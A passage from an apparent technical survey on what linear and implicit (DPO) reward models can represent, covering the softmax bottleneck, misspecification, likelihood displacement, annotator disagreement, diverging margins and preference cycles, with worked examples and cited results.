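This is the most literal case of a linear head over unembeddings. The rows of U are now the fixed points, and the change in the hidden representation is the head, which differs for each prompt. By the same midpoint argument, a token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows can never have the highest implicit reward, however the hidden representation changes.

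*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the corresponding result for ordinary next-token prediction. If a token's row lies in the interior of the hull, every hidden representation h has a larger inner product with some other row, so some other token is more probable. The interior token's probability is therefore always below one half. In the paper's example, "America" is nearly certain after "the United States of", but it is a relatively rare word, so its row might be short and fall inside the hull.

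They tested small recurrent language models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. For each word, they recorded the highest probability it reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. In one 50-dimensional model, the average was 0.004% for words classified as interior and 44.3% for the rest. With 200 dimensions, the figures were 0.113% and 99.0%. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and has no hull constraint, gave the top interior words of the 200-dimensional model 12.5% on average, so the data alone don't explain their low probabilities. But the method for finding interior words was approximate, and in another family of models the gap narrowed greatly, to 40.0% against 97.3% at 200 dimensions.

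Linear programming can test exactly whether any h puts a given token first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, combined this test with a faster search to check 150 public models. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had a token that could never come first, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Those 13 were all 512-dimensional models from one collection, and their 427 affected tokens were mostly single characters and encoding artifacts; only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no affected tokens in either.

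These checks cover models from 2022 or earlier, most of them far smaller than current ones, but greater width makes unreachable tokens less likely. With randomly chosen rows for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected none beyond about 30 dimensions. Their test also differs slightly from the one needed for an implicit reward, because many of the translation models add a trained constant to each token's logit. This constant can help an interior token come first in probability, but if it stays frozen, it cancels from the implicit reward.

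Even if a frozen U can rank any token first, it cannot produce most complete rankings of the vocabulary. With 50,000 rows and D = 2,048, it allows fewer than 10^12,800 of the more than 10^213,000 possible orderings, by Cover's count. If U is free to vary and a single h_x is fixed, every ordering is possible.

### The rank of the logit matrix

Even if training can choose both U and all the hidden representations, D still limits which probabilities the model can produce. The logits form a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. This table is the product of a matrix with D columns and a matrix with D rows, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most D. Each prompt's log-probabilities are its logits minus a constant, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get the distribution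 wrong for at least one prompt, however powerful its network. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced this limit as the softmax bottleneck.

An implicit reward model with fixed representations has a reward table equal to βHWᵀ plus a constant for each prompt, where the rows of H are the prompt representations. The table's rank is again at most D + 1. If training also changes the network, the rewards depend on two logit tables, one for the trained model and one for the reference model, and the bound rises to 2D + 1.

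The bound restricts exact rewards much more than rankings. In the earlier example of N prompts with N different favourite tokens, two dimensions were enough to rank each favourite first. Making each favourite's reward exceed every other token's by exactly 1 takes at least N − 1 dimensions with fixed representations, because the required reward table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, apart from a constant for each prompt.

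The number of dimensions needed for ranking depends on the sign rank. In a table of prompts against tokens, with a plus for each preferred token and a minus for every other token, the sign rank is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) studies search engines that score a document by the inner product of its vector with a query's vector. This is the same problem, with prompts as queries and tokens as documents. The paper proves that scoring every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query requires at least r − 1 dimensions, where r is the sign rank. For thousands of prompts with different favourites, the sign rank is 3, so the lower bound is 2 dimensions, which matches the construction above.

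*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) gives the same lower bound for predicting missing facts in a database. It notes that the sign rank is usually much smaller than the ordinary rank, but that computing it is NP-hard. The smallest sufficient D is therefore hard to determine when both h_x and U can vary. The problem is much easier when h_x is fixed, because linear programming can then decide whether some U ranks all the pairs correctly.

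It is less clear whether the bottleneck harms real language models. Yang and colleagues argued that the true log-probability table of natural language has a very high rank, but said that a rigorous proof would be difficult. Their evidence was that prediction improved when they averaged several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 51.1 to 47.69 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text at the time. Those 2017 results came from small recurrent models with a few hundred dimensions, so they don't establish how much the limit harms a model with thousands.

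*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that, despite the rank limit, a model with D of at least 2 can still identify the most likely token and give it almost the right probability. In principle, then, the limit does not harm a model that always outputs its top choice. Two dimensions would be impractical, however. If 50,000 unit-length rows were spaced evenly around a circle, giving one token a probability of 99% would require a hidden representation nearly 700 million times as long as a row.

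*Lost in Backpropagation* also treats the bottleneck as a training problem. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the training signal has one component per vocabulary token at the logits, but U compresses it to D numbers on its way back into the network. Under the fixed-representation assumption, no signal goes back into the network, so this problem does not arise, but it could arise when developers train the whole implicit model.

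Logits may be even more constrained than the bound of D implies. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built larger tables, with a row for each opening text and columns for the next-token logits after many possible continuations. The bound on one-token logits does not limit the rank of these tables, but low-rank tables still approximated them well for a wide range of models. This pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pre-training. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank d if every such table has rank at most d. Real models meet this definition only approximately.

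Golowich and colleagues approximated one prompt's row by a weighted combination of rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, and generated a coherent continuation from that combination. Relations like h₃ = h₁ + h₂ may therefore hold approximately among far fewer than D prompts. An approximate relation still allows the matrix to fit opposing preferences, but only by using the small part of h₃ that the other prompts don't account for, so the normalised margin is small.

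## What changes when responses are longer than one token?

With one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, both kinds of reward model reduce to linear separation. When responses are longer, the explicit model's margin is still ⟨u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩, with one difference vector per pair, so Gordan's theorem and the linear-programming test still apply. The implicit reward, however, becomes a sum over the response's tokens, and the softmax normalisers no longer all cancel in the margin.

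### Normalisers that don't cancel

Let y₁, …, y_L be the tokens of a response, and let h_k be the hidden representation of the prompt together with the first k − 1 of them. Then

ln π(y | x) = Σ_k [⟨U_{y_k}, h_k⟩ − A_k(U)], where A_k(U) = ln Σ_w exp⟨U_w, h_k⟩.

The inner products are linear in U, but the log-normalisers A_k are not. Two responses to the same prompt share their hidden representations up to and including the position t where their tokens first differ, so their log-normalisers cancel up to that position. After it, the texts differ, and usually so do the representations and the log-normalisers. The margin is therefore

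m = (a part linear in U) + β Σ_{k>t} A_k⁻(U) − β Σ_{k>t} A_k⁺(U) + constant,

where the superscripts mark the dispreferred and preferred responses and the constant comes from the reference model. Even "Yes" and "No" are two tokens long if the model also scores the end-of-text token after them.

The margin stops being linear because the model normalises separately at every token, and length alone would not have this effect. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also considers a model that normalises once over whole responses, with π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp⟨θ, ψ(y)⟩ for a fixed feature vector ψ(y). The normaliser cancels, so the margin β⟨θ, ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻)⟩ is linear at any length. Explicit and implicit training then have the same solution and need the same amount of data. Real language models don't normalise this way, because there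 are too many possible responses to sum over.

The extra terms can also make the training loss non-convex in U. Each A_k is a convex function of U, and the loss −ln σ(m) is convex and decreasing in the margin m. Terms from the preferred response enter m with a minus sign, which preserves convexity, but terms from the dispreferred response enter with a plus sign, which may not.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let D = 1 and let the vocabulary be {a, b}. The preferred response is "aaa" and the dispreferred one is "bab". Let the hidden representation be 1 after "b" and after "ba", and 0 everywhere else. Let s = U_a − U_b, which is 0 in the reference model. Then "aaa" has probability 1/8 for every s, while "bab" has probability σ(s)σ(−s)/2.

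| s | Probability of "bab" | Margin | Loss with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.3% | 1.71β | 0.17 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.71β | 0.17 |

Both s = 3 and s = −3 rank the pair correctly, because "bab" contains both tokens in the places where s matters, and a strong leaning towards either token makes "bab" less likely. Their average, s = 0, gives a tie. If the margin were linear, the average of two settings that rank every pair correctly would also rank every pair correctly. Training starts at s = 0, where the slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent never changes s. Gradient descent is therefore no longer guaranteed to find a perfect fit whenever one exists, although this example is contrived to produce a zero slope and real models are unlikely to start at such a point.

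For small changes to U, the margin is still approximately linear. In their derivation of how implicit rewards change during training, Razin and colleagues show that the gradient of ln π(y | x) with respect to U is

Σ_k (e_{y_k} − π(· | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})) h_kᵀ,

where π(· | …) is the vector of next-token probabilities. Subtracting this matrix for y⁻ from the one for y⁺, at the starting U, gives an input matrix for each pair, as in the one-token case. If the input matrices of all the training pairs are linearly separable, a small enough step in the separating direction ranks every pair correctly. Linear programming can check this. A failed check proves nothing, however. In the example above the input matrix is zero, yet almost any change to s ranks the pair correctly. Nor can we always scale a successful step up to get larger margins, because the curved terms may eventually outweigh the linear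 ones and reverse a ranking.

### What an unrestricted language model can represent

These difficulties disappear if π can be any distribution over responses, because every reward r then has an equivalent implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by taking π to be the distribution that maximises the penalised objective for r. Its implicit reward is r(x, y) − β ln Z(x). Since β ln Z(x) doesn't depend on y, the margin between any two responses to the same prompt is the same as under r.

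For example, suppose β is 1 and three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0. Then Z is 3.78, the new probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, and the implicit rewards are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, each 1.33 below the original. Because probabilities must sum to one, the implicit form can represent exactly one reward function from each set of equivalent reward functions.

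A language model can express this distribution token by token, since any distribution over sequences factors into next-token distributions. But the next-token distributions it needs may be complicated. Shi and colleagues write them as the reference model's next-token probabilities multiplied by exp(q*/β) and renormalised. For the last token of a response, q* is the reward. For an earlier token, it is

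q* = β ln E[exp(q*(next token)/β)],

where the expectation is over the reference model's choice of next token. The early tokens therefore have to reflect how likely the reference model is to finish well from there.

Suppose β is 1, a correct answer has reward 3 and an incorrect one has reward 0. If the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time after opening with token a and 50% of the time after opening with b, then q* is 1.07 for a and 2.36 for b. The implicit model has to multiply the reference model's odds of b against a by 3.6 before generating any of the answer. An explicit model only needs to output 3 or 0 at the end of the response.

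Computing q* exactly can be very hard because it requires summing over every possible continuation. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing earlier work, states that for some standard language models and simple pass-or-fail checks, no token-by-token model can match the distribution obtained by discarding failed responses.

### What a model with limited parameters can represent

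Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual way to train an implicit reward model, minimises the standard loss with β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object that its derivation lets π be any distribution, whereas a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can express only a small subset of reward functions. If the reward behind people's preferences lies outside that subset, the model is misspecified. They prove that DPO, even with unlimited data, then settles on the expressible reward that best matches the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data.

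The outcome can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. A model with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Ranking the second response above the first requires a negative θ, and ranking the first above the third requires a positive one, so no θ ranks all the pairs correctly.

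If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes θ positive, and the model favours the first response over the second, even though the second is the best of the three. When the other two pairs are equally common, this happens if the data compare the first and third responses more than about 3.65 times as often as either other pair. If the data compare only the first and third responses and β = 10, θ ends at 0.1, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and the same β would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 2.02.

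Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted reward can fall outside the restricted subset. In their tests, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that under misspecification, the model that fits the preferences best need not be closest to the optimal model, unless the objective worsens in proportion to a model's distance from the optimal one.

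A linear head on fixed representations is also restricted in the rewards it can represent, as the midpoint example showed, so misspecification alone doesn't favour either kind of reward model. Shi and colleagues work out when each restriction matters. They compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an explicit reward model and then uses it to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by its final policy's average true reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

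| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimal distribution? | Better final policy |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equal, and both optimal |
| yes | no | RLHF, or equal |
| no | yes | DPO, or equal |
| no | no | equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise it varies |

They argue that the second row is more typical than the third for a policy and a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to fit q* while the reward model only has to fit the reward. In small experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, they froze layers to restrict either the policy or the reward model, and the results agreed with the second and third rows.

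Fitting q* can also take more data than fitting the reward. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token responses where the first token's part of the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, an explicit model designed to exploit this sparsity can reach an error of order (k ln d)/n. For the implicit model, no method can do better than order d/n once n is large, because the first token's q* includes the expected reward from the second token, which generally involves all d features.

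The advantage may be modest at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that effective reward heads use 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With d = 2,048 and constant factors ignored, the explicit model's error would be smaller by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.1. Razin and colleagues object that the result needs non-standard reward models and an estimation method tailored to a particular true reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't directly cover three or more tokens. But they did find the predicted pattern with ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, where the explicit reward models outperformed the implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

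### Does ranking responses well require generating good ones?

Razin and colleagues use a theorem and an experiment to argue against one explanation of why implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. The explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce correct answers, which is often harder than recognising them. It can seem right because an implicit reward model is also a language model, and training it to reward correct answers raises their probability relative to incorrect ones.

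Their Theorem 1 concerns tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. Write C(x) for the set of correct responses to a prompt x. The theorem states that an implicit reward model can reward every correct response at least δ more than every incorrect one even if

π(C(x) | x) ≤ π_ref(C(x) | x) · exp(δ/β)

for every prompt. The construction multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaves the incorrect ones alone, and divides everything by a normaliser Z(x). Correct responses then have the reward δ − β ln Z(x) and incorrect ones −β ln Z(x), so the margin is exactly δ. Since Z(x) is greater than 1, no correct response becomes more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as before.

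If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts and δ is 2β, the new model ranks every pair correctly but answers correctly only about seven times in a million. Razin and colleagues also state the result in terms of prompt length, calling a model an efficient generator if its probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially as prompts get longer. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit model that ranks every pair correctly need not be one either, because exp(δ/β) stays constant as prompts grow.

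That constant can be enormous, however. If every correct response outscores every incorrect one by at least δ, then π/π_ref is at least exp(δ/β) times as large for each correct response as for any incorrect one. The odds of generating a correct response must therefore grow by at least this factor. With β = 0.01, the value in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, a margin of 1 means a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which would turn a one-in-a-million success rate into near certainty. So a large margin over all incorrect responses requires good generation, unless correct responses were extremely rare under π_ref. A small positive margin is enough for perfect accuracy and doesn't require good generation. Large margins on a finite set of pairs don't require it either, since the probability taken from the dispreferred responses can go to responses outside the set.

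The theorem also allows π to be any distribution. As β shrinks with δ fixed, the constructed distribution approaches the one that discards all incorrect responses, which, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, real models sometimes cannot reach. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an actual network can learn to rank correct answers first without being able to produce them.

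Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a random graph with 10 vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred response was an ordering of the vertices that forms such a cycle, and the dispreferred response was an ordering that doesn't. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, updating the whole network. They used 1,000 of these examples for training and another 200 for testing.

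| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

These are averages over three runs. The implicit model's lead in test accuracy is fewer than three pairs out of 200, which is weak evidence that it is better, but it clearly wasn't worse. The generation test used one sampled response per graph from each implicit model, on both training and test graphs. No success in 1,200 attempts means that a model's true success rate is probably below about 0.25%. Graphs with 8 or 12 vertices, other edge densities and other values of β gave similar results.

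The task may be easier than it sounds. The graphs average about 17 of 45 possible edges. If the dispreferred orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would join nodes with no edge between them, so a model could reject most of these orderings without checking every step. The main point still holds, because a model that can recognise cycles by a shortcut still can't generate them. But it remains unclear whether implicit models do equally well when the incorrect answers are nearly right.

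Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, also use the gap between generating and verifying, but to explain why RLHF tends to produce better policies than training directly on the preferences. This needs explaining because passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. Of the explanations they examine, they find most support for one that relies on verifiers being simpler than generators. Preference data are enough to learn a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies optimal for some simple reward model.

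The Hamiltonian-cycle result is compatible with this. If that implicit model were trained with DPO and deployed as a policy, it would be a useless generator, even though its rewards rank cycles almost perfectly. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why DPO policies lag behind RLHF policies, and deny only that these gaps explain why implicit reward models rank unseen responses less accurately.

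### Reward margins and likelihoods

When the margin is positive, the dispreferred response can still be more likely than the preferred one, as an earlier example showed. The preferred response may also be no more likely than it was before training. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −10. The table shows two possible results of training.

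| | ln π(preferred) | ln π(dispreferred) | Margin | More likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −10 | 0 | dispreferred |
| Result A | −18 | −12 | 4β | dispreferred |
| Result B | −25 | −30 | 15β | preferred |

In result A, the dispreferred response is still e⁶ (about 400) times as likely as the preferred one. The margin would have to exceed 10β to reverse this order, because the reference model starts with a log-likelihood gap of 10.

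*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. It finds that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's order. The more strongly the reference model favours the wrong response, the lower the loss has to fall before the order changes. With β = 0.1, a log-likelihood gap of 10 requires a loss below 0.31 on that pair, and a gap of 50 requires a loss below 0.007.

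Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If 70% of people prefer y⁺, the ideal margin is ln(7/3), or 0.85. With β = 0.1, this raises the log-probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻ by 8.5, which is too little if the reference model favours y⁻ by 10. The paper therefore computes an idealised ranking accuracy, the level that perfect optimisation would reach. Many leading models at the time fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of it. A pair in the wrong order by likelihood can still have a positive margin, so low ranking accuracy doesn't show that these models were poor implicit reward models.

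In result B, the margin is much larger and the preferred response is now the more likely of the two, but both have become less likely. The preferred response's probability has fallen by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The loss for the pair is lower than in result A, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

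*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability, and shows that it can be harmful. When a language model is trained to refuse unsafe prompts, probability can move from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning, making the model less safe even though all the training pairs favour safety. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose preferred and dispreferred responses are too similar. It derives a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity, from the model's hidden representations, and finds that removing the pairs with high length-normalised scores prevented the loss of safety.

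## What happens when no linear head can satisfy all the preferences?

Gordan's theorem can show that no linear head ranks every training pair correctly, but it does not explain why. There are three common causes. The network may give the same features to two responses that people distinguish, or put a response in the wrong place in feature space, for instance exactly between two worse ones. Annotators may disagree about a pair. The preferences may also form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a.

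When no linear head can satisfy all the preferences, checking the labels for cycles helps locate the fault. If no prompt's labels contain a cycle, a table with one reward per response can satisfy them all, so the fault lies in the representations or in the restriction to a linear head. If some prompt's labels do contain a cycle, no reward function can satisfy them all. Two labels that disagree about the same pair of responses are enough to create a cycle.

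### When annotators disagree

Suppose two of three annotators prefer y⁺ and the third prefers y⁻. Averaged over the three labels, the loss at margin m is

(2/3) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (1/3) ln(1 + e^m).

The loss is lowest at m = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where σ(m) = 2/3. If the developers keep only the majority label, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as m grows.

| Margin | Loss with all three labels | Loss with the majority label only |
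|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ln 2 | 0.637 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 1.049 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 3.333 | 0.00005 |

When a linear head can rank every pair as its majority label does, no finite weights minimise the loss, and the margins depend on how long training runs. Take a single pair with a difference vector of length 1, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. For small steps, the margin m satisfies e^m + m = t + 1, so it passes ln 2 at t = 1.7 and reaches 10 at about t = 22,000. The margin grows the same way whether people split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, because the pair has one majority label in either case. The head can therefore order the responses correctly even though its margins don't measure how strong the preferences are.

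Keeping every label gives finite margins here, but it can reverse the majority's order. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, so the majority preferences contain no cycle. Minimising the loss still gives b a reward about 0.31 higher than a's, which predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a when only 40% do. This happens because each response's predicted average win rate must match its actual one at the minimum, and b wins 70% of its comparisons while a wins 60%. Ranking by average wins is called the Borda count in social choice theory. The result is defensible here because every annotator ranks b first or second.

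When each pair has only one label, a head can estimate the strength of a preference only by pooling pairs. If 300 pairs share a difference vector and 200 of their labels point one way, the best margin is again ln 2. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, a head can usually fit every label separately, including the third that went to the minority answer, so nothing forces it to pool them.

### Diverging margins in DPO

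*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) described early on how this affects DPO. If everyone prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite margin between them, so the trained model must give y⁻ a probability of zero. This holds however large β is, even though a larger β is meant to keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

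Small samples produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y⁺, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one annotator the labels are always unanimous.

Explicit reward models use the same loss, so in theory their margins diverge too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust because, in practice, the reward model underfits such labels, partly because developers regularise it. The reinforcement learning stage then balances a finite reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. This protection comes from how developers train reward models, not from the linear head.

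IPO, the alternative proposed by Azar and colleagues, replaces the log odds of a preference with its probability, which can't exceed 1. If the model can fit a pair independently of all others, the IPO loss is lowest at an implicit margin of p − 1/2, where p is the share of labels favouring y⁺. The margin is 1/2 when the labels are unanimous and 1/6 when they split two to one in favour of y⁺. IPO did better than DPO in their tests on small problems with a few possible responses.

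*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves, for a model with a separate parameter for each response, that the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever every dispreferred response has zero probability and every preferred one has a positive probability, however small. A larger β slows the approach to this outcome but doesn't change it. The paper proposes fitting the language model to the output of a reward model instead. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that DPO also pushes its estimates towards certainty on pairs where people are almost evenly split. *Generalized Preference Optimization* places DPO and IPO in one family of losses.

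Other work changes which judgements the model can learn from. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that DPO's derivation doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, and substitutes preference models that allow ties. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which is about explicit reward models, argues that training should capture both which response is better and by how much.

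### Why cycles defeat every scalar reward

For any rewards, the margins around a cycle sum to zero:

[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that under the Bradley-Terry model, any preference probability above one half requires a positive reward margin. A cycle of three preferences would need three positive margins, but margins are differences between rewards, so they must sum to zero around the cycle. The implicit reward also gives each response a single number, so it can't fit a cycle either. The no-cycle condition for one prompt ruled out cycles in the same way for one-token responses.

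Pooling the preferences of annotators who are each consistent can produce a cycle. If one ranks the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a and a third c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Matching each two-to-one majority requires a reward margin of ln 2, so the margins around the cycle would have to sum to 3 ln 2, but they always sum to zero. The loss is lowest when all three responses have equal rewards. Any rewards that rank them a, b, c agree with two of the three majority preferences but give a higher loss.

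It is hard to tell from ordinary data how common real cycles are. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 94,000 judgements comparing 19 models' answers to questions about videos. They combined the judgements into a graph with 57,998 arrows, each linking a preferred answer to a dispreferred one, and deleted arrows until no cycle remained, which left 45,036. But the original graph had fewer than two judgements per arrow, and with so few labels, cycles arise by chance. Suppose a scalar reward fits people's preferences exactly, the rewards of a, b and c are spaced ln 2 apart, and one annotator labels each pair. The three labels will form a cycle 18% of the time. So the share of arrows they deleted, 22%, doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

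### The representation-rationalizability result

A richer representation lets a reward model distinguish more responses, which may expose more cycles in the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) aims to measure both effects. It assumes that each annotator has a private utility for every response and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled probability p̄ of preferring one response to another is the average over annotators. The reward is g(φ(x, y)), where φ is an embedding and g can be any function, linear or not. The embedding therefore restricts the reward only by forcing responses with the same embedding to have the same reward.

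Their excess loss is the reward model's loss minus that of a predictor that knows every p̄. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that φ can't tell apart from a given pair. The excess loss is then exactly

E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(m))],

where KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost by merging responses. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the reward fits the preferences that remain visible. The split is exact because the reward gives the same margin to all pairs that φ can't tell apart.

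Dong and colleagues illustrate it with the three-way cycle above. The table gives the losses per pair of different responses under the best reward for each embedding.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges a and c | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Merging a and c hides the cycle, because b loses to one of them as often as it beats the other. Separating them moves the loss to the other term without changing the total.

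The paper concludes that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. But it also assumes that the embeddings are nested, meaning that any two responses that look the same at a higher dimension also look the same at a lower one. A head on the higher-dimensional embedding can then reproduce every reward available on the lower-dimensional one, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise with dimension. The agreement cost can rise, but the embedding loss falls by at least as much.

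Their main theorem bounds the excess loss from below by

2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

Here e is the mean squared difference between p̄ and p̃. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ, with less weight on cycles containing a lopsided pair, and ℓ is the log odds of 1/2 + δ. The paper shows that e can't rise with dimension, while a lower bound on P can't fall. However, lower bounds that move in opposite directions don't prove that the loss itself has a minimum in between. In the three-response example, with both responses drawn at random and repeats allowed, the lowest excess loss is 0.038 for both embeddings, but the bound is 0.037 for the embedding that merges a and c and at most 0.012 for the one that separates them.

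The theorem also covers only rewards whose predicted probability for each pair is no further from one half than p̃ is. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it can exclude the best reward. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and they split evenly between a and c. The loss is lowest when the margins are about 0.22 for a over b, 0.22 for b over c, and 0.45 for a over c, but the condition requires a margin of zero between a and c. The paper's version for DPO has a separate error, 8e in place of 2e, which would make the excess loss at least 0.148 when a and c are merged, nearly four times its actual minimum.

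The experiments used synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. The researchers grouped items by their embeddings and fitted one reward per group. As the dimension rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. For explicit rewards, nesting means that the best achievable total cannot rise with dimension, so an observed rise must come from the fitting or the estimation. For DPO, the researchers kept the trained policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so they measured that policy rather than the best one available. With limited data, a richer representation could still fit noise and do worse on new pairs. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes the pooled preferences are known exactly.

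### What the remedies can repair

The table assumes that each remedy is the only change.

| Remedy | Merged responses | Best response midway between two others | Diverging margins | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear head | no | yes | no | no |
| Training the whole network | yes | yes | no | no |
| A bounded target, as in IPO | no | no | yes | no |
| Pair scores from linear embeddings | no | no | no | yes |

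A flexible enough non-linear head can give any reward to any response, provided the responses have different hidden representations. In practice the gain may be small. In *You Only Judge Once*, a two-layer head with 2,560 inputs and 1,024 hidden units averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, against 64.0% for a linear head. Of the five non-linear functions the researchers tried in the hidden layer, only one beat the linear head. They also trained the network underneath, which could already have changed the representations so that a linear head could rank the responses.

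Training the whole network can separate merged responses too, but it still produces one reward per response. It can also make the margins more likely to diverge, because it can change every representation and so fit more of the accidental labels. Dong and colleagues prove that their joint training of embedding and reward needn't reduce either term of the excess loss, and that it can converge only where the reward is constant. This result doesn't apply to training a network on a fixed set of pairs, because their procedure also shifts the distribution of responses towards those with high rewards after every round.

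To represent a cycle, the model has to score pairs. One approach puts both responses into a single input and trains the network to predict the winner. This can represent any preferences, but the number of runs needed to compare every pair of K responses grows with K², and swapping the two responses can change the prediction. *You Only Judge Once* processes all the candidates in one run and gives each a score that can depend on the other candidates. Scores from a single run always form an order, but separate runs on a and b, b and c, and c and a could produce a cycle. This joint scoring raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. The ability to represent cycles can't explain gains on the paper's own two benchmarks, because their correct answers are rankings without cycles.

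Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, need only one run per response. Their general preference model gives each response a vector v with an even number of entries and scores a pair by

s(a over b) = ⟨Rv_a, v_b⟩,

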